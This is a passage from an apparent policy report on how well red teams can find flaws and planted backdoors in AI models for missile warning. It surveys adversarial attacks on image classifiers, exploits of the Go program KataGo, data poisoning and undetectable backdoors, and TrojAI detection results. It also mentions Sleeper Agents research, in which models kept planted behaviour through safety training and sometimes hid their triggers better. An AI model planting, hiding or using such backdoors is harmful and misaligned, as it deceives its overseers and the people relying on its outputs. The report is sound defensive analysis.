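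For example, a system might have 100 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones. The first team finds 30% of the easy flaws and the second team 20%, and each finds 1% of the hard ones. The first team reports 30 + 10 = 40 flaws, and the second 20 + 10 = 30. About six findings should overlap, nearly all of them easy flaws. These are the same figures as before, so the formula again gives about 200, but the true total is 1,100. The overlap mostly shows how thoroughly the teams covered the easy flaws, while a rival with years to search would be working through the hard ones.

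When the teams search differently, the formula errs the other way and gives too high a total. For example, take one model's average of 2,774 findings in PROBE as the first list and the maintainers' 2,457 fixes as the second. The model found 7.6% of the fixed bugs, or about 187, so the formula gives a total of around 36,000. Paina and colleagues used the rate of repairs to estimate that maintainers would fix only 7,200 to 9,400 of the bugs within ten years. Part of the difference comes from invalid findings and from bugs that maintainers would never fix, but part probably comes from people and models looking in different places.

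When two teams find few of the same flaws, many flaws may remain, or the teams may only be looking for different things. Two teams with the same training and tools might also find mostly the same flaws and still miss most of what a rival would find. The owner therefore needs to know how the teams searched as well as what they found.

### Whether a model's failures can be counted

All these calculations depend on being able to tell when two findings are the same flaw. In conventional software, two findings count as one bug if fixing the underlying cause of either would also fix the other. Paina and colleagues used this rule to match their reports. It is workable because an engineer can usually identify the lines of code responsible and change them without disturbing the rest of the program.

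A learned model's failures cover regions of input and can't be traced to a faulty line of code. If a warning model misses a launch seen through thin haze at a certain angle, it will probably miss one seen from half a degree to the side. Suppose one team finds 40 scenes that fool the model and another finds 30. If only identical scenes count as the same flaw, the teams probably have none in common, and the formula divides by zero. If the scenes are grouped by broad cause, such as haze or glare, both teams may have found the same five causes, and the estimated total is five.

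*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) examined AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks, across 18 combinations of attack scenario, agent software and model. It sorted the successful attacks into 117 "concepts" and grouped these into wider families. On average, two combinations shared about a third of the families found in either. The failures were regular enough to classify, and some families recurred across different models. But the count depends on where the researchers drew the boundaries between categories, and the study compared systems under attack, not teams of attackers.

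To adapt the rule about repairs to models, an owner could retrain the model on the failures one team found and check whether the other team's deceptions still work. If they don't, both teams had found the same flaw for practical purposes. But the same two findings could count as one flaw or two depending on the retraining, because a larger or more varied set of examples might correct more of the region.

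Which of Anderson's two products a warning model resembles depends on the size of these regions. If the model's failures lie in a few large regions, it is like the product with 1,000 bugs, where a thorough defender has almost certainly found whatever a casual attacker finds. A model with many small regions of failure is more like the product with a million. In RAND's photograph experiment, a substitute model served the attacker nearly as well as an exact copy. That result offers some support for large regions, but it is weak evidence about infrared images of a launch.

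### Measuring the overlap directly

A government could estimate *c* without counting flaws. It would ask one team to play the rival for a year or more, with only the access a rival could plausibly get, and to record the attack methods that worked in a sealed file. A separate red team would then run a normal test without seeing the file, and the owner would make its usual repairs. Afterward, the first team would try its recorded methods on the repaired system. The share that no longer worked would be an estimate of *c* that accounts for slow or incomplete repairs. If the methods tended to fail in groups, that would show how closely they were related.

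The exercise would need many methods to give a precise answer. If 45 out of 50 sealed methods stopped working, the estimate of *c* would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The chance that at least one of a rival's five separate methods survives would then be anywhere from roughly 15% to 70%. If many of the 50 were variations on the same idea, the uncertainty would be greater.

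The main weakness is that the pretend rival comes from the defender's own side and may think like the red team. Intelligence agencies would make a better stand-in, because they already search for flaws in secret and keep some of them. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding which flaws to keep and which to disclose. An official with access to both sets of records could count how many of the flaws that the agencies held in a warning system's software when a red-team test began were found by the testers and fixed by the owner. For a learned model, an agency would first have to develop a set of ways to deceive it. A result near RAND's 6% would mean that a rival kept almost all its options after the test, while a result of 98% would reduce the chance that at least one of five separate methods still worked to about 10%.

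## Do learned models keep failing as the search goes on?

If a warning model had only a few ways to fail, testers could eventually find and repair them all, and it would not matter whether a rival searched in the same places. But if new failures keep turning up for as long as people look, a rival can find another one after each repair. The evidence comes from more than a decade of public attacks on learned models by researchers. Most of these attacks involved photographs, text or board games, and the attackers usually had a copy of the model to practise on.

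### Defences that failed a second test

Several of the best-known studies re-tested defences that other researchers had reported as effective. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten of the detection methods they tested, which seven papers had proposed over the previous year, with both white-box and black-box access. Many of the detectors also missed attacks that were not designed to evade them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that several weak defences combined were not much harder to beat than each one alone.

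*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and bypassed seven. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated thirteen more, all from recent papers at leading conferences.

The usual cause was that people had tested their defence with attacks not designed against it. When such an attack fails, the weakness may be gone, or the attack may just no longer be good at finding it. Athalye and colleagues found that some defences disrupted the standard search without removing the inputs that fooled the model. An adaptive attack, which is designed against the specific defence, avoids this confusion.

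By 2020 adaptive attacks were the accepted standard, and the developers of the thirteen defences had tried to use them, but incompletely. Tramèr and colleagues reported that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each must be carefully tuned to its target. The pattern continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

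A red team with two weeks is also likely to use ready-made attacks. DARPA's Armory testbed runs published attacks, so a good score on it is like passing the first round of testing in these papers, as the defences did.

In these re-tests, researchers defeated 42 of 44 defences, not counting combinations. That 95% rate may not hold for all defences, because researchers choose which ones to re-test and a failed attack makes a less attractive paper. Nicholas Carlini also co-wrote all four studies, so the record partly reflects what a few exceptionally skilled attackers can do. The people who built the defences were specialists too, yet they missed the failures. A red team could easily miss such failures as well, while a state would need only a handful of people as good as Carlini to find them.

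### How far image models have come

Image models have become harder to fool since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 models trained on adversarial examples. In the most popular test, the models sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. A standard set of four attacks searches for changes that produce a wrong answer, altering the brightness of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

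The best model sorts 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly and 75.28% under attack, so a slight change turns a right answer into a wrong one for about 18 photographs in every 100. All 98 models on this test average 53.44% under attack. On ImageNet, a harder collection, 30 models average 46.69%, even though the attacker may change each pixel only half as much. These scores are a real improvement on the small undefended model in RAND's photograph experiment, which kept only 8% accuracy when the attacker had an exact copy of it, though the two tests differ in several ways.

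Each score is an upper limit, because a better attack could only lower it. The scores also apply only to small changes of one kind. *Auto-ART* (2026) takes ten models from the same public ranking and argues that testing them against several kinds of change exposes worst-case failures that testing against one kind misses.

Robustness also makes a model less accurate when nobody is attacking it. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs right, and the most robust one makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures. Part of this difference comes from the models' designs. The robust models on this test are on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but about 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. In missile warning, the extra mistakes would be false alarms and missed launches. The owner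 would face them every day but benefit from the robustness only if someone attacked.

None of the 98 CIFAR-10 models dates from after 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have moved on to language models.

### Go programs that lost to weak players

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give several reasons why a model that doesn't fail should be easier to build for the board game Go. The best programs are far stronger than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a program doesn't have to play worse in ordinary games to become harder to exploit. Go programs also learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

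KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public. Before each move it searches possible future positions, and researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These programs could run KataGo on any position but could not see its weights.

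The researchers' first program won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100), or 0.13% of what KataGo's training had taken. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule that blocked the trick, and their program lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So they trained another, using about 2,223 GPU-days. It won 97% of its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits and 96% against the version with the new rule. At ten million visits, which would take a good home computer more than an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games.

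This program loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring. A warning model's stated confidence could similarly mislead operators who relied on it.

Ordinary play had not revealed the weakness. KataGo had trained against itself for more than 15,000 GPU-days, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness. A search aimed only at making KataGo lose found it with a small fraction of the computing power used in KataGo's training.

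Once the search had found the weakness, people could use it without a computer. A Go expert on the team studied the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs the same way. For a warning system, the equivalent would be a deception that takes years of computing to discover but a rival can steal or copy in an afternoon.

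### Three attempts to repair them

KataGo's developer began adding examples of the ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the original attacking program had almost stopped winning, and anyone testing with only that program would have concluded that the problem was solved. Wang and colleagues trained their program for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

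Tseng and colleagues, who included several of the same people, then tested three defences. The first was the developer's continuing repairs. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the attacker. The third was a new Go program they built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. Newly trained opponents beat all three, and most of them again exploited rings of stones.

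| Program under attack | Visits per move | Opponent's training effort as a share of the program's | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
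| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

(The 10% is Tseng and colleagues' estimate, while Wang and colleagues had put it at 14%. The 467% looks odd because the new program had only 563 GPU-days of training. Most of the opponent's effort went into the original attacking program, and adapting it took about 409 GPU-days.)

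KataGo's opponents did not do steadily worse as it was repaired, which suggests that it was not running out of failures. At 4,096 visits, their win rate fell from 97% to 47% after the first repairs, then rose to 65% and 75% against later versions that had been repaired further in the same way. The opponents' training did get longer in absolute terms, from about 2,200 GPU-days to between 3,400 and 4,500. One opponent also exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, winning 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits after training with 6% of the effort used to train KataGo.

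The nine-round version shows that a stalled search can mislead testers. A fresh opponent won 81% of its games against this version at 512 visits, but stalled at 4% at 4,096 visits after 1,401 GPU-days of training. A second fresh opponent also stalled. A tester with only these two results might have concluded that the program was safe when it looked that far ahead, yet the attacker from the ninth round won 59% of its games at the same setting. That attacker had about five times as much training, counting all the earlier rounds.

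During the nine rounds, too, three of the intermediate versions held up well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the final attacker beat all three at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had stopped improving and that those versions were no stronger than the last.

### Redwood's classifier

Missile warning needs a model that almost never makes one kind of mistake. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build one for a much simpler task. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, trained a classifier to read three sentences of a story and reject a proposed fourth if it introduced an injury to any character. They then paid people to find injuries that the classifier missed, trained it on the results and repeated the process.

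Training the classifier on its failures roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find another. When they had a software tool to help them, the average rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44.

The researchers saw no improvement on ordinary text across four successive versions of the classifier. They collected about 100,000 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. One version missed three of these, and the others missed two each. A conventional test would therefore have rated all four highly and about equally, although a contractor could find a failure in any of them within an hour on average.

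Measuring such rare mistakes by sampling more text would take a lot of labeling. By the 3/*n* rule, a classifier would have to catch about three million injuries without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in a million. Since only 2.4% of the passages contained an injury, the researchers would have had to label about 125 million passages.

The classifier achieved its low error rate partly by rejecting about a quarter of harmless passages. This did little harm because the software could write another sentence, but a warning system cannot replace the heat sources it detects. If it detected 1,000 harmless ones a day, the same rate would produce about 250 false alarms.

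In September 2022, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that Redwood's first announcement had been more optimistic than the results justified. The goal had been a system that never failed as far as its makers could tell, and the project fell well short. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced an example of a blatant injury that the classifier rated as 99.9% likely to be harmless, which was enough to pass even the strict setting.

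Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and kept using it, and most of their examples were borderline cases. The researchers searched differently and found worse failures. Ziegler did not think the project had shown that the approach can't work, because the model was small and the team would have made several choices differently with hindsight.

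### Ninety days under open attack

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with a clear rule for when a defence has succeeded. The model must classify each picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers get the complete model and may submit any picture, as long as every human judge agrees on what it shows. A single confident mistake breaks the defence, and the first model to last 90 days wins half the prize money.

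This is far stricter than the CIFAR-10 test, which limits the attacker to slight changes and accepts a model that fails on a quarter of the pictures. The main contest was to begin only after someone had convincingly beaten a warm-up with three fixed attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes a model trained in response to the challenge and shows altered pictures that the model still classified correctly. These few examples are encouraging, but the model's developers chose the attacks, which the contest was meant to prevent.

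The rule would need two changes before anyone could use it for missile warning. A government can't publish its warning model and offer a prize, so it would have to employ the attackers itself. It would also have to count the hours they work instead of the days that pass, because ninety days is weak evidence unless capable people spend them attacking the model.

Abstaining is the harder problem. In the contest, a model could abstain on every picture an attacker submitted and still win if it answered correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. If a warning model abstains, someone has to look at the raw data or wait for another sensor, which might be enough for a rival that wants to delay a warning by a few minutes.

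### Where failures become scarce

Some of the evidence favours the defender. Blocking a known attack usually takes little computing. During the nine rounds of Go training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, and the later versions lost only a few per cent of their games to attackers they had already met. Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks may fully secure it. That would require ways of finding attacks with much less computing.

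Defences can also make new attacks take more work, as Redwood's training did and as the UK AI Security Institute found with language models' safeguards. But the 26 minutes needed to attack Redwood's final classifier would have to double another 19 or 20 times to reach the 300,000 hours in the earlier example of fifty analysts.

Testers can succeed most completely when a model has so few possible inputs that they can try them all. Wang and colleagues note that researchers can calculate a program's exact worst case in some small games, but not in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions.

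Some warning software might be small enough to test on every possible input. Northrop Grumman's filter for false tracks uses an object's speed, shape and altitude. If each were a single number with 1,000 possible values, there would be a billion combinations, and a computer that checked 10,000 a second would finish in about 28 hours. The owner would then have a complete list of the filter's answers, but someone would still have to decide which were wrong. The list also wouldn't cover mistakes in measuring the speed, shape and altitude.

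This advantage disappears quickly as the model takes in more information. If the filter used ten successive readings of each quantity instead of one, there would be 10^90 combinations.

### What a warning classifier has in common with these models

Like the photograph classifiers, a model that looks for launches in infrared images has far too many possible inputs to test one by one. But a rival who can only change the scene can't set each pixel separately and has to work with objects, heat, weather and timing. RAND's desert test suggests how much this restriction matters. If a few quantities can describe every scene the rival could produce, testers have a much smaller space to search, perhaps small enough to cover thoroughly.

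That smaller space helps only against an attacker outside the network, because someone who can alter the data after it leaves the sensor faces no physical limits. Physics also permits some changes much larger than those in the CIFAR-10 test. A model that withstands slight changes to every pixel might still fail when a decoy or an unusual flight path changes the scene completely.

Warning models have less real data to learn from than KataGo did. KataGo could generate as many real games as its developers were willing to pay for, since a game against itself is a real game. Missile launches are rare by comparison, and no satellite has ever observed a nuclear attack, so developers have to fill the gap with simulated launches. KataGo had a serious weakness despite a good record over a huge number of real games, so a good record over far fewer launches can't rule one out in a warning model.

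Scarce data also makes repairs harder to trust. Redwood's classifier may have learned to recognise its attackers' style, and a warning model retrained on simulated deceptions might likewise learn the simulator's quirks. It would then pass every later test on that simulator but still miss real deceptions.

A rival would also be in a different position from Wang and colleagues, who could play against KataGo as often as they liked and saw at once whether they had won. A rival would need a good copy of the warning system to search that way. The government's testers already have the real model, so the Go results are a more direct guide to what they could find than to what a rival could find. The results suggest that a search aimed at making the model fail would find weaknesses that years of normal operation had not revealed.

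### When a search has run dry

If testers ran such a search on a warning model and found nothing, that would prove little. After two failed searches, like the two that stalled in Go, we could say with 95% confidence only that another search of the same kind would have at most a 78% chance of succeeding. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 failures in a row. At 1,401 GPU-days each, those searches would use about 83,000 GPU-days, nearly three times the compute behind the nine-round version of KataGo. A government could afford this for a model that matters so much, but 59 runs of one method might all miss the same weakness. The searches would have to start from different ideas, and people would have to adapt each one to the model's current defences.

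The owner would also need to know that the teams were capable of finding failures. It could give them an older version of the model with known weaknesses, without telling them what the weaknesses were. If a team can't find them, its failure to find anything in the new version is weak evidence that the new version is sound. The time spent on the older version also helps show how long to test the new one. If the teams needed 500 hours to break the older version, stopping after 600 hours on its replacement would be premature.

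A search for failures in a warning model could reasonably count as exhausted if many teams with full access and different approaches had each broken the older version, then spent perhaps a hundred times as long on the current one without finding a new failure. The owner could then estimate the minimum effort an attack would take for rivals who search in similar ways. KataGo has not come close to this standard, since each new version in these studies lost to an opponent that took at most about a quarter as much effort to train.

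## Can testers find what was planted before they arrived?

The weaknesses discussed so far got into the software by accident. A rival with years to prepare could also plant one before any tester sees the system. It might corrupt the training data, a pretrained model the developers build on, a software library or the hardware. The tests that GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts, and an intruder who stays in a contractor's network for years may be able to reach the data, models and libraries.

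### A trigger only the planter knows

Testers and rivals both have to search for an accidental failure. But an attacker that plants a backdoor chooses the trigger, so it already knows how to activate the backdoor and can pick a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in a program that sorts pet photographs, so that it answers "cat" whenever 40 particular pixels show a certain pattern of black and white. There are 2^40 such patterns, or about 1.1 trillion. Even a tester who knew which pixels mattered and tried a billion random patterns would have about a 0.1% chance of hitting the right one. At 10,000 patterns a second, testing every pattern would take about three and a half years. With 50 pixels it would take about 3,600 years, and the planter would have to do hardly any extra work.

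However many random patterns fail, the planter's first attempt will work.

A rival that plants a backdoor also has less need for a good copy of the finished model, because it doesn't have to search the model for a weakness. Updates may not help the defender, since each new version can learn the backdoor again if the corrupted examples stay in the training data. But the rival has to get in early and then trust that the backdoor survived everything the developers did afterwards.

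### How little a planter has to change

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Researchers used to assume so, which would make the largest models the hardest to corrupt. The team trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. These documents trained a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

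The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned text was 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the smaller set of examples that developers use to adjust a finished language model.

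Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtler one might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through, though in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They studied only language models, so the figure of 250 may not hold for an infrared image classifier.

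### What the undetectability theorem proves

Guessing is a poor way to find the pet program's backdoor, but a tester who studied the code might notice it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor even from that tester. Their developer trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the developer can flip the classifier's answer to any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient test can tell the classifier from one that an honest developer would have trained. (A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.)

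The theorem covers every kind of classifier when testers have only black-box access. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester would in effect have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

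A black-box red team would therefore see the same results whether or not the classifier had such a backdoor. An owner who put the chance of a backdoor at 5% before the test should still put it at 5% afterwards, even if the team were more skilled or had longer in the system. Robustness tests have the same problem. A classifier could look exactly like one that withstands every slight change to its inputs, even though whoever planted the backdoor knows how to slightly change any input to fool it.

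The black-box construction may not fool a white-box tester, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide the signature check from someone reading the code. Their white-box result is stronger but covers only two types of network with a single hidden layer, in which the developer draws the first set of weights at random and trains only the last. The dishonest developer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a tester who has the weights, the training data and those random numbers cannot detect the tampering.

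For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. For the other type, the proof assumes that nobody can efficiently find a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other within a large set of randomly connected points.

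Developers of practical networks usually go on to train every layer. The researchers call their result a proof of concept and left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor would survive that training. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with size, so it gives no figure for how long testing a particular small model would take.

A rival that can corrupt the training data but not the training process is in a weaker position. Goldwasser and colleagues thought existing statistical methods could probably detect traces of poisoned data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have this kind of secrecy. If the examples taught the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could train another model to recognise it too.

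Those examples are hard to get because they have to include inputs that set off the backdoor, and a rival saving its trigger for one attack would not supply any. Kaneko's proof also does not cover tampering with the weights or the random numbers, the methods used in the undetectability theorem.

### What detectors have found

The theorem shows that some backdoors cannot be detected, but a real attacker might use a cruder one. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme called TrojAI to find out how well people could detect backdoors. In each round, research teams submitted software that estimated which models in a set had backdoors. The government kept the test models secret. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives scores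 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that the software rated every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one.

The most successful approach was trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. It worked acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds. The table gives the best team's results in 17 of them.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best team's score |
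|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Language tasks, 2021–2022 | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00 |
| Android app files | 1 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

A clean result from a detector with scores like these is useful. If the owner puts the chance of a backdoor at 5% before testing, and the detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, a clean result would lower that estimate to about 0.6%. A flag would raise it to only about 32%, so roughly two in three flagged models would be clean.

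These figures apply only to backdoors like the ones in the test. The four best language-model detectors all scored 1.00 on backdoors that worked at least 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a separate question-answering round, the median drop in score from weaker backdoors was under 0.05. A rival with only one chance to blind a warning system would want a reliable backdoor, the kind that detectors found most easily in the language-model round.

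Detectors also tended to learn quirks of the round they were built for. Many were very sensitive to how a model was trained, and a method that worked on one kind of model often failed on another until its designers adapted it. The worst result in the table was for network traffic, and no round used satellite infrared images.

Some clean models set off the detectors because they had learned a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans and warn that an attacker could exploit them too. The owner of a missile warning model would want to repair such a weakness whether or not someone planted it.

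More recent detectors are better but have been tested on small samples. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a test of the weights flagged every backdoor, but it also flagged two of six clean models when the training settings changed. A correction removed both false alarms. The gap between clean and backdoored models was still much narrower on other models than on the one the test was developed for, and the threshold for one of those other models depended on a single clean model.

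Black-box testers sometimes find ordinary backdoors too. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection in Fine-Tuned Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested two ways of repeatedly querying six language models, which found planted triggers in 2.16% and 0.83% of attempts, with almost no false alarms. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only 1 of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor. A language model may reveal a trigger by repeating memorised text, but a classifier that returns only "launch" or "no launch" cannot reveal one this way.

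Another kind of detector checks inputs while a model is in use and flags those that set off a backdoor. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), one such detector scored between 0.987 and 0.992 on an 8-billion-parameter language model with a simple trigger. Some other methods did worse on a complex trigger. On a warning system, the flag would appear during the attack, and the crew would have only minutes to decide what to believe.

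### Control, retraining and removal

An owner can also reduce the danger without finding the backdoor, mainly by changing how they build or use the model. These methods aren't red teaming, because they don't involve attacking the model.

The most direct defence is to control the data and the suppliers. The system's owner could record where every training example came from, refuse pretrained models from outside and limit who can change the code. This takes time and rules out much of the public data and software that make machine learning affordable. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet all such material. Controls on suppliers also do little to stop an insider who already has permission to change the data.

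The owner could instead train a new model from scratch, using its own staff, computers and random numbers. That would discard any backdoor in the old weights, but not one that comes from the data or a shared software library. The owner would have to pay for the whole training run again, and would need the expertise it may have hired a contractor for.

Briefly retraining the suspect model takes fewer resources but is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can build a network that the standard method of further training leaves unchanged. Reese and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which safety training failed to remove planted behaviour from language models. Training on adversarial examples sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour. A red team whose findings are used in training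 could unknowingly have the same effect.

A contractor could also supply a mathematical proof that it trained the model as agreed. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it takes considerably more computing than training alone. Such a proof helps only when the owner specifies the whole training procedure and needs the contractor just for its computers.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a way to remove some backdoors without detecting them. Their method runs the suspect model on other inputs, chosen at random, and uses those outputs to calculate the answer for the original input. Whoever planted the backdoor may have corrupted the model's answer for the original input, but can't have corrupted most of the others, or the model would fail an ordinary accuracy test.

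They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs. To add 20 and 30, the owner could pick a random number, such as 7, and use the program to compute 20 + 7, then 30 − 7, then the sum of the two results. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

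The method works only if the correct answers follow a fairly simple rule, such as a nearly linear formula or a shallow decision tree, and even then it can lose accuracy. The basic guarantee for linear rules lets errors grow by a factor of 20 times the number of input values, so a model that reads 10 values and is usually right to within 1 unit would be guaranteed only to within 200 units. A later version in the same paper does better if the noise in the data is harmless. The method also has to use fewer resources than training a new model, or the owner could just train one instead. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

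### A small classifier trained on simulated launches

If the government builds a warning classifier from classified or simulated data, an attacker can't poison it by posting a document on a website, as they could with most of the models in these studies. The training data may also be small enough to inspect. If 250 of 100,000 training scenes were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. With the same sample size and number of poisoned documents, the chance would be about 0.2% in the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used, which would hold about 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones.

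The auditor would still have to recognise the poisoned scene, and Reese and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which no single poisoned example looked suspicious. Simulated data also concentrates the risk, because one person who can alter the simulator can alter every scene it produces.

A small model is also practical to retrain several times, and the TrojAI teams found that analyzing weights worked best on small models when the teams had other models for comparison. They also found that a network much larger than its task requires gives an attacker more room to hide a backdoor. For missile warning, a small network is therefore safer than a large one adapted from some other use.

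A component with a small enough input may have no room for a secret trigger. The filter for false tracks in the earlier example had only about a billion possible inputs, or 30 bits, so a 40-bit trigger would not fit. An infrared image has far more room, but a rival outside the network would have to get its trigger through the satellite's optics. The optics would blur or lose many patterns that work on a computer, as the drone's camera did with the RAND team's printed patterns.

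No public study has tested whether people can find backdoors in a model of this kind. A government could run a version of TrojAI with realistic infrared data. One team would plant backdoors through the data, the simulator, the libraries or the weights, and another would examine a mix of clean and backdoored models without knowing how many of each there were. If the testers found all of 100 planted backdoors, they could say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 3% of backdoors like those. To know whether a rival could plant a different kind of backdoor, the government would also need a proof that white-box undetectability does or does not extend to fully trained networks, and reliable records of everyone who could have changed the model or its data.

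## Does automated testing help the defender more than the rival?

Much of the case against short tests assumes that people search for the vulnerabilities. DOT&E's red teams had too few skilled operators and too little time, and both shortages take years to fix. AI systems can now do part of the work, day and night, in as many copies as their owner can pay for. A rival can run them too, so automated searching doesn't necessarily favour the defender.

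### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran a contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on real open-source programs. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in these programs. Together the systems found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair, and each completed task cost about $152. In the semi-final a year earlier, the teams found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

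The seven teams spent a total of about $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A weapons programme or a rival state could easily afford that.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by contestants and organisers, later counted 25, of which the systems had repaired 12. These flaws are stronger evidence than the planted ones of what the systems can do on ordinary software, but nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed.

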